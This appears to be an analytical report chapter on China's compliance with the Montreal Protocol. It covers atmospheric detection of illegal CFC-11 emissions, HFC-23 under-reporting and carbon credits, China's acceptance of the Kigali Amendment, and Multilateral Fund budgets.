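Technology may have brought China under the protocol's limits by making compliance cheap. Dugoua's results support this for the world as a whole, and the refrigerator projects support it for some Chinese factories. New substitutes lowered the cost of the cuts (c in the participation condition), even for factories that never received a grant. But this can explain China's compliance better than its decision to join. When China joined in June 1991, it had received little beyond its early work with the EPA, and the first fund money for the refrigerator demonstration came two years later. At most, the government joined because it expected to get technology.

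Chinese companies would probably have entered the refrigerant business even without the Montreal Protocol, because China already had CFC factories, its own fluorspar and an enormous home market. But they would probably have become the world's largest makers of CFCs rather than HFCs, since hardly anybody would have paid several times the price of a CFC for a substitute if CFCs had remained legal. The treaty created the demand for HFCs, and its later deadlines for China let Chinese factories go on making them after competitors in rich countries had to stop.

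India was covered by the same Article 10A, had access to the same fund and faced broadly the same deadlines, yet it has only one maker of HFC-134a. So technology transfer under the treaty can't be the main reason for China's dominance. Cheap raw materials, a large home market and a larger closure payment are better explanations, although India's experience doesn't show how much each mattered.

The case studies are also poor evidence of what the grants achieved, because they follow factories that received help. A better study would compare Chinese foam makers that received grants to give up HCFCs with those that a ban forced to convert at their own expense. If the firms without grants switched about as quickly and stayed in business, the ban was the main reason firms switched. The grants mattered a good deal if many of the firms without them closed or kept using HCFCs illegally.

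## Air measurements and inspections: CFC-11 and HFC-23

When HCFCs became scarce and expensive, some Chinese foam makers illegally turned to CFC-11, which China had reported phasing out by 2010. Scientists found the gas by measuring the air. The treaty's reporting system could not detect this because it relies on figures from governments, which can't report production they don't know about.

### How air samples reveal emissions

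Two networks of stations track these gases around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and an international group of research institutes runs the other, AGAGE. Many of the stations are in remote places such as northern Alaska, Tasmania and the South Pole, where the air is well mixed and far from any factory. Air samples from these stations show how much of a gas has built up in the atmosphere as a whole.

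Scientists work out emissions from the way that amount changes:

emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives CFC-11 an average lifetime of 52 years. Without new emissions, the amount in the air would therefore fall by about 1.9 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.8 per cent a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 1.1 per cent. The atmosphere then held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11, so emissions were about 66,000 tonnes a year.

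Between 2014 and 2018 the decline of CFC-11 in the air slowed to 0.5 per cent a year. Emissions were now replacing 1.4 per cent of the roughly 5.6 million tonnes in the air each year, or 78,000 tonnes. By this rough calculation, annual emissions had risen by 12,000 tonnes, close to what scientists found with fuller models.

CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. An error in the assumed lifetime shifts the emissions estimates for both periods by similar amounts, so scientists know the increase in emissions much better than the total.

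The samples also give a rough idea of where a gas comes from. Air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres, so a new source in the north raises concentrations there first. To locate a source more precisely, scientists need a station downwind of it. When polluted air reaches the station, the concentration jumps above its usual level. Scientists then use a weather model to trace the air back over the places it crossed, and a statistical method to find the pattern of emissions that best accounts for months or years of these jumps.

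Air measurements are a check on governments because they detect a gas no matter who made it or whether anyone reported it. But they don't show whether the gas was made recently. CFC-11 stays in insulating foam for decades and leaks out slowly, so some emissions are legal and expected long after the last factory closes. Scientists had to rule out old foam as the source before accusing anyone of illegal production.

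### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. They used NOAA's global network, which takes hourly readings at five sites and weekly flask samples at twelve. The source of the increase was in the northern hemisphere, and at least part of it was probably in East Asia. AGAGE's separate measurements also showed a rise, but a slightly smaller one.

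Leaking old foam was an unlikely explanation, partly because it would not raise emissions of carbon tetrachloride. This chemical is the raw material for CFC-11 and can escape while factories are making the gas, so new CFC-11 factories would raise its emissions. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017 and then fell back, according to Chipperfield and colleagues.

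Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced a large share of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations downwind, mainly Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. The jumps in CFC-11 at Gosan were stable from 2008 to 2012 but grew from 2013 to 2017, when some reached 50 to 70 parts per trillion above a background of about 230. Park and colleagues (2021) found that in 2018 and 2019 the jumps shrank to about their 2012 size.

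Chipperfield and colleagues bring these results together:

| | Rise from 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 (tonnes a year) | Fall by 2019 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 13,000 ± 7,000 | 18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,000 ± 4,000 | 10,000 ± 3,000 |
| Eastern China's share | 60 ± 40% | 60 ± 30% |

Eastern China could have caused between a fifth and all of the rise. Any remainder may have come from other parts of China, whose air seldom reaches Gosan, or from countries with no station nearby. The evidence against eastern China is still strong, because its emissions rose and fell along with global emissions.

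### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, found out who was using the gas. Its investigators covertly bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers online and tested them, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024). They found CFC-11 in "white agent", a ready-mixed ingredient for the rigid polyurethane foam that insulates buildings. The EIA estimated that China emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. This is higher than the central estimate from the air measurements for eastern China, but the two are compatible given the margins of error.

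The EIA thought two government policies had led foam makers to use CFC-11. In 2012 China tightened its fire-safety and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the legal gas for this kind of foam. HCFC prices rose, and firms could save money by secretly returning to CFC-11. The treaty counts a tonne of HCFC-141b as 0.11 ODP tonnes, so each tonne of CFC-11 did about nine times as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne of the gas it replaced.

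If the EIA is right, the HCFC programme helped cause the problem. The fund was paying China to cut its supply of HCFCs, which raised their price for every foam maker, but only 60 foam makers received grants to convert in the first stage. Yang's account does not establish whether the firms that cheated were among those 60. If few of them were, larger or more widely spread grants might have prevented some of the cheating.

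### From denial to inspections

China at first disputed the accusations. At the parties' July 2018 meeting, its delegation praised the *Nature* paper but denounced the EIA for spreading "baseless accusations" gathered by illegal methods. Yang, who attended the meeting, reports that the authorities had by then looked into 19 companies named by the EIA. They had found no evidence against nine, were waiting for test results on one and were still investigating the other nine.

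The government changed its approach within weeks. Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies across the country. They found products containing CFC-11 at 10 companies. They also found two sites that had made the gas, with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November China told the parties that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak". A second national campaign followed in the summer of 2019. In the two campaigns together, inspectors found three production sites, all small and hidden.

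These finds are far too small to explain the CFC-11 measured in the air. Making CFC-11 and blowing foam with it release only 25 to 45 per cent of the gas, and the rest stays in the foam. An extra 7,000 tonnes a year of emissions from eastern China therefore implies illegal production of about 16,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year. China's legal CFC factories made 55,000 tonnes a year before the fund paid to close them.

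The air measurements are hard to reconcile with Yang's view that the small size of the hidden sites suggests there was no widespread return to CFC production. The 29.9 tonnes may be only what inspectors found on the day, but three small workshops could hardly have made as much gas as the measurements imply. Either many more workshops existed or larger plants shut down before inspectors arrived. Emissions still fell sharply, so the threat of being caught probably reduced them more than the raids did.

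The government also changed its rules and equipment:

- It gave inspectors portable detectors, because nobody can tell by looking whether a ready-mixed foam ingredient contains CFC-11. It also set up a hotline that paid rewards for reporting illegal activity.
- In 2019 it closed a gap in the law. The rules punished production without a permit, but it was unclear whether this covered a chemical that was already banned and for which no permits existed. The environment ministry ruled that it did.
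- It began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, which anyone making CFC-11 needs.
- In 2024 it amended the main regulation on ozone-depleting substances to raise the penalties substantially and to add new offences.

China also invited the EIA to Beijing to discuss enforcement, and Yang notes that the reforms covered everything the group had recommended.

The episode did little lasting damage because scientists caught it early. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. If CFC-11 emissions had stayed at their 2002–2016 average, the delays would have been about 7 years worldwide and 20 years over the Antarctic. The amount of CFC-11 that the illegal factories left in foam is uncertain. It could be as much as 112,000 tonnes in eastern China alone, and it will leak out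 for decades.

### Did donors withhold any money?

There is no sign that they did. Yang mentions no cancelled payment and concludes that China's quick response allowed it to avoid "formal attribution and penalty".

The penalty clauses in China's funding agreements were poorly suited to dealing with illegal CFC production. The HCFC payments depended on HCFC limits, which China had met. The World Bank's CFC project had closed in 2013, so donors had little or no CFC money left to withhold by the time anyone knew about the illegal production. The treaty's compliance committee was not much better placed to respond, because it relies on figures that countries report themselves.

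Donors could still threaten to give less. At the July 2018 meeting, Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. The parties did not follow through on this warning. In 2023 they agreed on the largest budget in the fund's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

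China therefore had reasons to act that did not depend on losing a particular payment. It wanted to keep its reputation for complying, and it expected to need the fund again for HCFCs and HFCs. Both reasons called for the same response, so nobody can say which mattered more.

### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Unlike the illegal CFC-11, HFC-23 comes mainly from the small number of licensed factories that make HCFC-22. To make HCFC-22, a factory replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In some molecules the reaction replaces all three, which produces HFC-23. Without controls, a factory makes between 1 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. According to IISD, HFC-23 has 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide and stays in the air for 222 years.

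Incinerating HFC-23 destroys it, but a factory gains nothing from doing so unless somebody pays or the law requires it. From the mid-2000s the payment came from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let rich countries meet their climate targets partly by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. A factory earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air.

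Because HFC-23 is so potent, the credits made the waste gas very valuable. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and a credit sells for $5. If HFC-23 amounts to 1 per cent of its output, burning the gas earns the factory $7.4 million a year. If the factory runs its reactors less carefully and the share rises to 3 per cent, it earns $22.2 million. It would also earn more by making HCFC-22 that nobody wanted. Yang cites Schneider (2011) as finding that the scheme led producers to make HFC-23 on purpose so they could burn it for credits.

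The credits led factories to destroy a large amount of HFC-23. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, record that factories in developing countries, mostly in China, burned nearly 10,000 tonnes a year in 2010 and 2011 under the scheme's checks. Reported emissions were also reliable in those years. From 1995 to 2014, they differed from measured emissions worldwide by an average of only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year.

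The market for these credits ended in 2015. That year, a gap opened between the emissions countries reported and those scientists measured, and it grew to about 15,000 tonnes a year within four or five years. Over that period, a few developing countries reported destroying the gas, or using it up as raw material, in amounts over 15,000 tonnes a year higher than before. If these reports were accurate, emissions should have fallen steeply, but they rose.

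Some factories may have turned off their incinerators when the payments stopped and kept reporting that they had destroyed the gas, but the treaty's technical experts told the parties in 2025 that any link with the end of the credits was speculative. At least some of the destruction that developing countries reported probably took place, because from 2015 to 2019 the gap was on average about 4,000 tonnes a year smaller than the reported destruction.

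### China's order and its reported emissions

China accepted legal limits on HFC-23 along with the rest of the Kigali Amendment. Its environment ministry issued an order that took effect on 15 September 2021, the day the amendment entered into force for China. According to IGSD's *China Takes Steps to Address HFC-23 Emissions in Advance of International*, the order bans factories from venting HFC-23 directly into the air. Unless they use or sell it for a permitted purpose, they must destroy it "to the extent practicable" with a technology that the treaty's members have approved. They also need storage tanks or another way to prevent sudden releases, and they must stop production if the equipment for destroying and storing the gas breaks down. The ministry can inspect factories for leaks.

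The measurements don't suggest that the order had made much difference by 2023. In the table below, the first column is based on measurements at Gosan and covers only eastern China, while the second shows what China reported for the whole country.

| Year | Measured, eastern China (tonnes) | Reported, all of China (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,000 ± 700 | 48 |
| 2021 | 4,600 ± 500 | 1,090 |
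| 2022 | 4,900 ± 700 | 637 |
| 2023 | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 |
| 2024 | No estimate yet | 938 |

Measured emissions had peaked at about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, so most of the fall came before the order. In 2023, the second full year under the order, eastern China still emitted about six times as much as the whole country reported. The difference of 4,700 tonnes has the same warming effect as about 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

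Part of the difference could be honest error. In December 2025 the ministry issued a standard method for calculating these emissions, which took effect in March 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) sets it out. A factory takes a daily sample from its reactor, measures the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 and multiplies this by its HCFC-22 output to get the amount of HFC-23 it has generated. (It may instead work this out from the chloroform it has used.) It then subtracts whatever it has destroyed, stored, sold or turned into other chemicals:

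emissions = HFC-23 generated − HFC-23 disposed of

The weakness of this method is that emissions are a small difference between two large numbers. In 2023 China generated about 19,300 tonnes of HFC-23 and reported emitting 902, so it must have counted about 18,400 tonnes as disposed of. If factories overstated that amount by 5 per cent, true emissions would be about twice what China reported. To account for the whole discrepancy in eastern China, they would need to have overstated it by about a quarter, and careless measurement seems unlikely to explain an error that large.

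The panel also describes how a factory anywhere could report zero emissions in good faith. If it tests its main vent four times a year, and the gas happens to be going to the incinerator on all four days, it will find no emissions. It would also miss leaks from storage tanks and waste water. Only inspections of individual factories could show whether this happens.

### How much of the gap is China's?

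Worldwide emissions of HFC-23 stayed at about 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the panel. For 2024, countries reported only 1,003 tonnes from the factories the treaty covers. Adding every other known source, such as the making of Teflon and computer chips, brings the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. The panel can't explain the remaining 10,000 tonnes or so, and it questions whether the reported figures are complete.

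In 2023, the latest year with estimates, eastern China emitted about 40 ± 5 per cent of the world's HFC-23, down from an average of 49 ± 11 per cent in 2008–2019. Its unreported emissions made up 40 ± 10 per cent of the global gap. China's share is probably larger by an unknown amount, because Gosan does not detect emissions from the whole country. China also generated 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that countries reported making in 2023, so one would expect it to have a high share of emissions even if its factories were no worse than those elsewhere.

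Other countries also under-report, including some that have never received money from the fund. Stations in Europe measured about 150 tonnes a year from Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and the Benelux countries in 2022 and 2023, but those countries had reported only about 20 tonnes for 2022. That error is proportionally at least as large as China's, though small in tonnes. It suggests that part of the gap comes from how factories everywhere calculate their emissions, so China's under-reporting may not all be deliberate.

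The parties have been careful about assigning blame. In November 2025 one delegation proposed asking the scientists for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Others objected to singling out a region, and the parties left the phrase out of the final decision. They also dropped a proposal to urge the Executive Committee to provide adequate funding for HFC-23 cuts in developing countries.

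The protocol's parties discussed the gap again in Kigali in November 2026. They decided to encourage countries to voluntarily share emission estimates based on air measurements, and to ask the scientific panel for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reports. David Fahey, one of the panel's chairs, had already said in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* that "the science is pretty clear" and that delegates had to decide whether the problem was important enough to act on.

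The treaty's phrase "to the extent practicable" will be an obstacle to any stronger action. In its own projects, the Multilateral Fund has taken the phrase to mean HFC-23 emissions of no more than 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output. Measured emissions in 2023 were 1.1 per cent of world HCFC-22 output. Emissions will continue after HCFCs are phased out, because the treaty doesn't limit the production of HCFC-22 for use as feedstock, which is growing.

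### Where nobody is measuring

Eastern China is under suspicion partly because it is one of the few industrial regions with a good air-monitoring station downwind. Regional measurements accounted for only 43 ± 10 per cent of world HFC-23 emissions in 2023. Since the Kigali limits began, scientists have had no estimates from regional measurements for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina. India reported zero emissions from five factories in both 2022 and 2023, and nobody can check this with air measurements.

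A simple comparison suggests that the unmonitored areas matter. The countries with at least some coverage, including China, generated 93 per cent of the HFC-23 reported for 2023, yet the areas that scientists could monitor emitted less than half of what was in the air. The rest must have come from unmonitored parts of those countries, from countries that report generating very little, or from a source that nobody has identified. China may be responsible for much more of the gap than Gosan can detect, or other countries may be escaping blame because of China's reputation.

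China has its own stations, but they have not filled the gap in measurements. Contamination from a nearby source stopped CFC-11 measurements at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, in mid-2011, shortly before the illegal production began. The station's data are not in the public archives. The government has since been preparing a national network that can detect ozone-depleting substances. If the government published the results, it could answer accusations with evidence, which it could not do in 2018.

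Plans for new stations elsewhere are moving slowly. In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess possible sites. By 2025 their advisers had identified ten locations, and the parties set aside another $100,000 to continue the work in 2026. At the Kigali meeting they could not agree on how host countries would operate the stations, so they made no decision.

Even with good coverage, the method is slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the first paper on the rise appeared in 2018. Scientists need several years of data to distinguish a new source from ordinary variation in the winds, so a firm that cheats for a year or two and then stops may never be detected.

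### What the payments could secure

Yang explains China's mixed record mainly by the number of firms. China has consolidated the production of ozone-depleting chemicals into about 50 companies, which have strict quotas and frequent inspections. So many small firms make foam that inspecting them all as closely would cost more than it was worth. The CFC-11 workshops that inspectors found were hidden and unlicensed, and there is no evidence that the factories the fund had paid to close were making CFCs again.

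This supports the fund's decision to pay for closing factories. An auditor can confirm that a plant is gone, and rebuilding it would be expensive and hard to hide. Grants to foam makers gave less certainty, because a foam maker can go back to an old gas by ordering different chemicals. The grants also reached only some of the firms that had a reason to cheat. For the rest, compliance depended on the price of the legal gas and the chance of being caught. In 2013 that price was rising and the chance of being caught was close to zero.

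But the number of firms can't be the whole explanation. China reports HFC-23 from only 23 facilities, all known to the government, and its figures for them are still far from what scientists measure. Unlike closing a factory, which happens once, running an incinerator costs money every day, so its owner has a reason to turn it off whenever nobody is paying or checking. If the missing HFC-23 comes from these facilities, dealing with a few large firms was not enough without continued checks.

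The fund's newer HFC-23 projects require independent verification before each payment. Mexico's reported emissions fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to almost nothing in 2024, and Argentina's fell from 33 tonnes to zero. These are the results donors hoped to pay for. The evidence comes from auditors' visits and the factories' own records, since neither country has an air-monitoring station that could confirm the reductions.

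## The Kigali Amendment: why China accepted HFC limits in 2021

Thirty years after joining the treaty, China had to decide whether to accept limits on HFCs, another family of gases. By then it was much richer and made more HFCs than any other country. The ban on trading HFCs with countries that had not accepted the limits was twelve years away, and, unlike in 1991, donors had not tied any of the fund's budget to China's acceptance. This makes the Kigali Amendment a useful second case, although the limits would cost China little for the first decade.

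### A baseline with room to grow

The amendment gives China the same schedule as most other developing countries. Each must keep its production and consumption of HFCs at or below a baseline from 2024, then cut them in steps to 80 per cent below it by 2045. The parties count HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the weight of the gas multiplied by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. A country can therefore meet part of its obligation by switching to HFCs with a smaller warming effect. A kilogram of HFC-32, for example, counts for about a third as much as a kilogram of R-410A, the mixture it replaced in many air conditioners.

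The baseline has two parts:

baseline = average HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline

The second part is included because developing countries were still phasing out HCFCs in those years and would replace some of them with HFCs. Suppose a country's HFC production averaged 100 units in 2020–2022 and its HCFC baseline was 60. Its HFC baseline would be 100 plus 39 (65% of 60), or 139.

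| From January | Cut from the baseline | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | 139 |
| 2029 | 10 per cent | 125 |
| 2035 | 30 per cent | 97 |
| 2040 | 50 per cent | 70 |
| 2045 | 80 per cent | 28 |

This country could raise its production by more than a third before reaching the 2024 limit. If production stayed at 100, the country would not have to cut anything until 2035.

China's HFC production baseline includes a large addition, equal to 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. This is 18,929 ODP tonnes, the same as its HCFC production limit in 2024. If all of this were HCFC-22, which has about 1,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, it would add about 620 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the HFC baseline. The true figure is lower because part of the total was HCFC-141b, which damages ozone more and warms the climate less.

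Even so, the 2029 limit is almost certainly above what China already makes. The limit is higher than a country's average HFC production in 2020–2022 if the HCFC addition is more than a ninth of that average. If China's addition were 400 million tonnes, its average would have to be over 3.6 billion tonnes for the 2029 limit to require a cut. The whole world emitted 1.45 billion tonnes of HFCs in 2020, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Production can exceed emissions because the gas stays in equipment for years, but one country's production is very unlikely to have been more than double the world's emissions. HFC production in developing countries, most of it Chinese, has also been falling since 2023.

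The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, has criticized the cap for leaving room for emissions to rise further. In *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, it cites a study by Xiaoyi Hu and colleagues that found China's emissions of three major HFCs had reached 206.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2022.

### From opposition to acceptance

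In 2009, Micronesia first proposed limiting HFCs under the ozone treaty. For four years China, India and other large developing countries objected that the treaty had no authority over greenhouse gases. In June 2013, China agreed with the United States to phase down HFCs, partly by "using the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol".

*Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) gives the fullest account of the change, based on observation of the treaty's meetings from 2017 to 2019 and interviews with participants. The 2013 agreement surprised Chinese industry. A scientist who advised the government told Yang that people in the field had expected limits, but "we did not know it came so soon".

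Chinese government policy contributed too, alongside American persuasion. In 2011 the government published a plan to reduce emissions of HFCs and other gases. Months before the agreement with the United States, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned manufacturers that it would not tolerate a continued refusal to discuss a phase-down.

The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night. China took almost five more years to accept it. The United States did not ratify it during Donald Trump's first term, although he signed a law in 2020 to cut HFCs at home.

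In April 2021 Xi Jinping told Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, that China had decided to accept the Kigali Amendment. Cool Coalition's *China Gives a Cool Boost to Effort to Reduce Global Warming* (2021) also describes later talks in which John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, the American and Chinese climate envoys, affirmed that both countries would phase down HFCs. China deposited its acceptance with the United Nations on 17 June, and the amendment took effect for China ninety days later, on 15 September.

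The United Nations' official notice, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021), brings the amendment into force for China "except for the changes to article 4". This exception applies to every party, because Article 4's ban on HFC trade does not start until 2033. China did not need to ask for the delay, and the ban will cover China when it starts.

In the notice, China chose to apply the amendment to Macao, but not to Hong Kong unless it later notifies the United Nations otherwise. It also declared that Article 5 does not apply to either territory, so neither can use the later deadlines for developing countries.

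### Why India asked for more time

China and India had bargained together since 1989, but they accepted different HFC schedules. Nine other countries, most of them around the Persian Gulf, accepted India's schedule.

| | China's group | India's group |
|---|---|---|
| Years used for the HFC average | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Limit begins | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10 per cent cut | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 80 per cent by 2045 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

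In 2015, India proposed delaying the limit until 2031 and having donors pay the full cost of converting factories, instead of only the incremental cost. It got a 2028 limit, and the fund still pays only the incremental cost. India ratified the amendment in September 2021, about three months after China, so the two countries differed much more over the schedule than over whether to join.

Yang attributes the split partly to exports. China supplied about a third of the world's exported air conditioners and 23 per cent of its refrigerators. By 2012 the Chinese market for both was largely saturated, so manufacturers were looking abroad, and rich countries were turning against HFCs. The European Union banned HFC-134a in the air conditioners of new car models in 2011. Some Chinese chemical companies were already preparing. In 2010 Changshu 3F Zhonghao announced a plant to make 3,000 tonnes of the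 substitute HFO-1234yf for DuPont.

Indian companies sold mainly at home, where they expected the market to grow by 10 to 12 per cent. SRF, the country's largest HFC maker, tripled its capacity in 2014. An early limit would have left it with expensive new equipment that it could not fully use. India's negotiators also wanted to wait for the patents on HFO-1234yf to start expiring, which was due to happen between 2025 and 2029.

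Yang's explanation is also political. Indian companies lobbied for delay, while several research groups argued that a faster phase-down would be worthwhile, and the Indian government chose a position between them. One group, CEEW, estimated that HFO-1234yf would eventually cost about three times as much as HFC-134a, while industry claimed seven or eight times. Chinese companies and researchers supplied their government with studies but had little control over how it used them. China accepted a limit starting in 2024, although three industries that accounted for 71 per cent of its HFCs by volume wanted it to start in 2027–2029, or at least after 2024.

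The Chinese government may not have gone as far beyond its industries' wishes as this suggests. The industry studies discussed when HFC use or emissions should peak, but the treaty's 2024 limit still allows use to grow, because the HCFC addition puts the limit above actual use. The commercial refrigeration industry had also judged that it could peak before 2024 and cut by 10 per cent by 2029, almost exactly the treaty's dates.

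As in 1991, the comparison with India cannot separate the effect of exports from that of politics. But the fund cannot explain why China agreed to move first, since both countries could apply for money under the same rules.

American diplomacy doesn't explain the difference well either, because the United States courted both China and India. In July 2014 it linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate change. India dropped its opposition to HFC limits that September, four months after Narendra Modi became prime minister. But some interviewees thought Indian companies and officials responded less to outside pressure than to fear that China would get ahead in markets, technology and financial help.

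### Exports, diplomacy and easy targets

China's export industry helps explain why the limits were tolerable, but chemical companies had recently paid to convert their plants to HFCs and opposed early controls.

The government's attempt to lead in the next technology was also disappointing. Between 2011 and 2013 Chinese air conditioner makers received $53.5 million from the fund and spent most of it converting production lines to propane. By 2015 they could make 4 to 5 million propane units a year. Yet almost all home air conditioners sold in China now use HFC-32. So China's reason for accepting the amendment can't have been that its manufacturers had already won the market for propane machines.

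Climate diplomacy best explains the dates. China made its commitments in 2013 and April 2021 in talks with foreign governments that had made climate change a priority. It had no treaty deadline to meet in 2021 and could probably have waited another two years without losing much. Dialogue Earth's *China's commitment on HFCs sends key signal* treated the ratification as a sign of China's wider intentions on climate. *Climate action booster* (Hu and Chen, 2021), published in the state newspaper China Daily, argued that China should go further and set a goal for all greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. One person interviewed for *Growing Apart* explained the government's reasoning by saying that "economics sometimes has to submit to politics".

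Diplomacy only partly explains why China chose this concession. The HFC limits were also attractive to announce because they required little at first.

China's national plan for 2025–2030 is consistent with this. Its rules for refrigerators (from 2026) and room air conditioners (from 2029) mostly make legally binding the changes that industry had already made. The room air conditioner rule does not cover units made for export, so Chinese factories can keep selling units with stronger gases to countries that still allow them.

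From January 2029, most other new refrigeration equipment must use a gas with no more than 2,500 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to IGSD's *China Issues National Plan to Strengthen the Management of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2025). From July 2029, the government will not approve new passenger-car air conditioning systems that use a gas with more than 150 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The car rule is stricter because it excludes HFC-134a. It starts as the patents on the main substitute, HFO-1234yf, are expiring, which should make that gas cheaper.

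The trade ban probably had some influence, even though it doesn't start until 2033. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) reports that American manufacturers still want to avoid losing foreign markets if the United States doesn't comply with the amendment. Chinese exporters have at least as much to lose. According to allAfrica, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, so a country still outside it in 2033 would have few places to sell HFCs.

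### What China could expect to be paid

China had good reason to expect some money, since the fund had been paying it for almost thirty years. But unlike in 1989, there is little sign that China made payment a condition of its acceptance. The Chinese industry studies from before Kigali that Yang examined did not estimate what the phase-down would cost companies or ask for government support, whereas Indian companies emphasized the cost. Yang argues that Chinese companies left out such figures because they knew the figures would not change the government's mind, so the omission does not show that they expected the phase-down to be cheap.

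The fund's spending on HFCs has been modest so far. According to the Ozone Secretariat, by October 2026 the Executive Committee had approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each. The total is about an eighth of what the fund had agreed to pay China alone for the earlier gases. There is little reason to expect large payments for closing Chinese HFC plants in 2027–2029, because China can probably meet its 2029 production limit without closing any.

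Donors made a similar argument about the whole fund when governments discussed its next budget in July 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had calculated the required cuts from countries' baselines, as the parties had instructed. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to use actual consumption, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). In the earlier example, the first cut is 14 units when calculated from the baseline, from 139 to 125, but a country that uses only 100 units has nothing to cut.

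China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that the budget should match the needs the panel had identified. China also opposed using a special method for individual countries, a change that could easily have reduced its own share. These positions show that China still wants the money, though they are weak evidence that it needs it.

### The budget for 2027–2029

In November the parties agreed on a total much closer to what donors wanted.

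| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $525.6 million | $360 million |
| Money carried over, with interest | $439.4 million | $335 million |
| Total | $965 million | $695 million |

New contributions fell by almost a third. They were the smallest since the fund's first budget, for 1991–1993, even without adjusting for inflation, according to past budgets listed by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The total budget is still the second largest in the fund's history because so much money was left over.

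The budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the panel estimated was needed. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum did not reflect real needs. If HCFCs cost as much as the panel estimated in May, only $122 million to $244 million of the budget would be left for HFCs and everything else.

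The United States accounts for part of the fall. Congress has halted US contributions, which had historically provided about a quarter of the fund's income, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. American delegates still took an active part in the July talks and criticized the panel for costing "scenarios that are maximalist".

But the loss of American money isn't enough to explain the result. New contributions fell by $166 million, and the American share of the new money in the previous budget, capped at 22 per cent, would have been at most about $116 million. Australia joined the United States in arguing that the last budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained about the amount carried over. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the earlier carry-over mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, so the carry-over is weaker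 evidence of overpayment than donors suggested.

Governments' public pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change also fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026, according to an analysis by the news site Carbon Brief in Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

### Should China still count as a developing country?

In 2022, the US Senate voted unanimously that China is not a developing country and demanded that it lose that status under the treaty. During the Kigali negotiations, some Indian companies and researchers had also argued that China was too developed to deserve the same treatment as India.

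China would lose a lot if it were reclassified as a developed country. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, while China has until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent. China would also be expected to pay into the fund instead of drawing on it. But the treaty has no automatic process for reclassifying China, so the other parties would have to agree to the change, and many developing countries might fear that they would be reclassified next.

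The dispute makes future payments less certain even if China's status never changes. Donors can't easily remove China from the list, but they can agree to smaller budgets and bargain harder over its projects. China accepted the HFC limits while it was still entitled to apply for money, so its acceptance doesn't show what it would have done if asked to cover its own costs.

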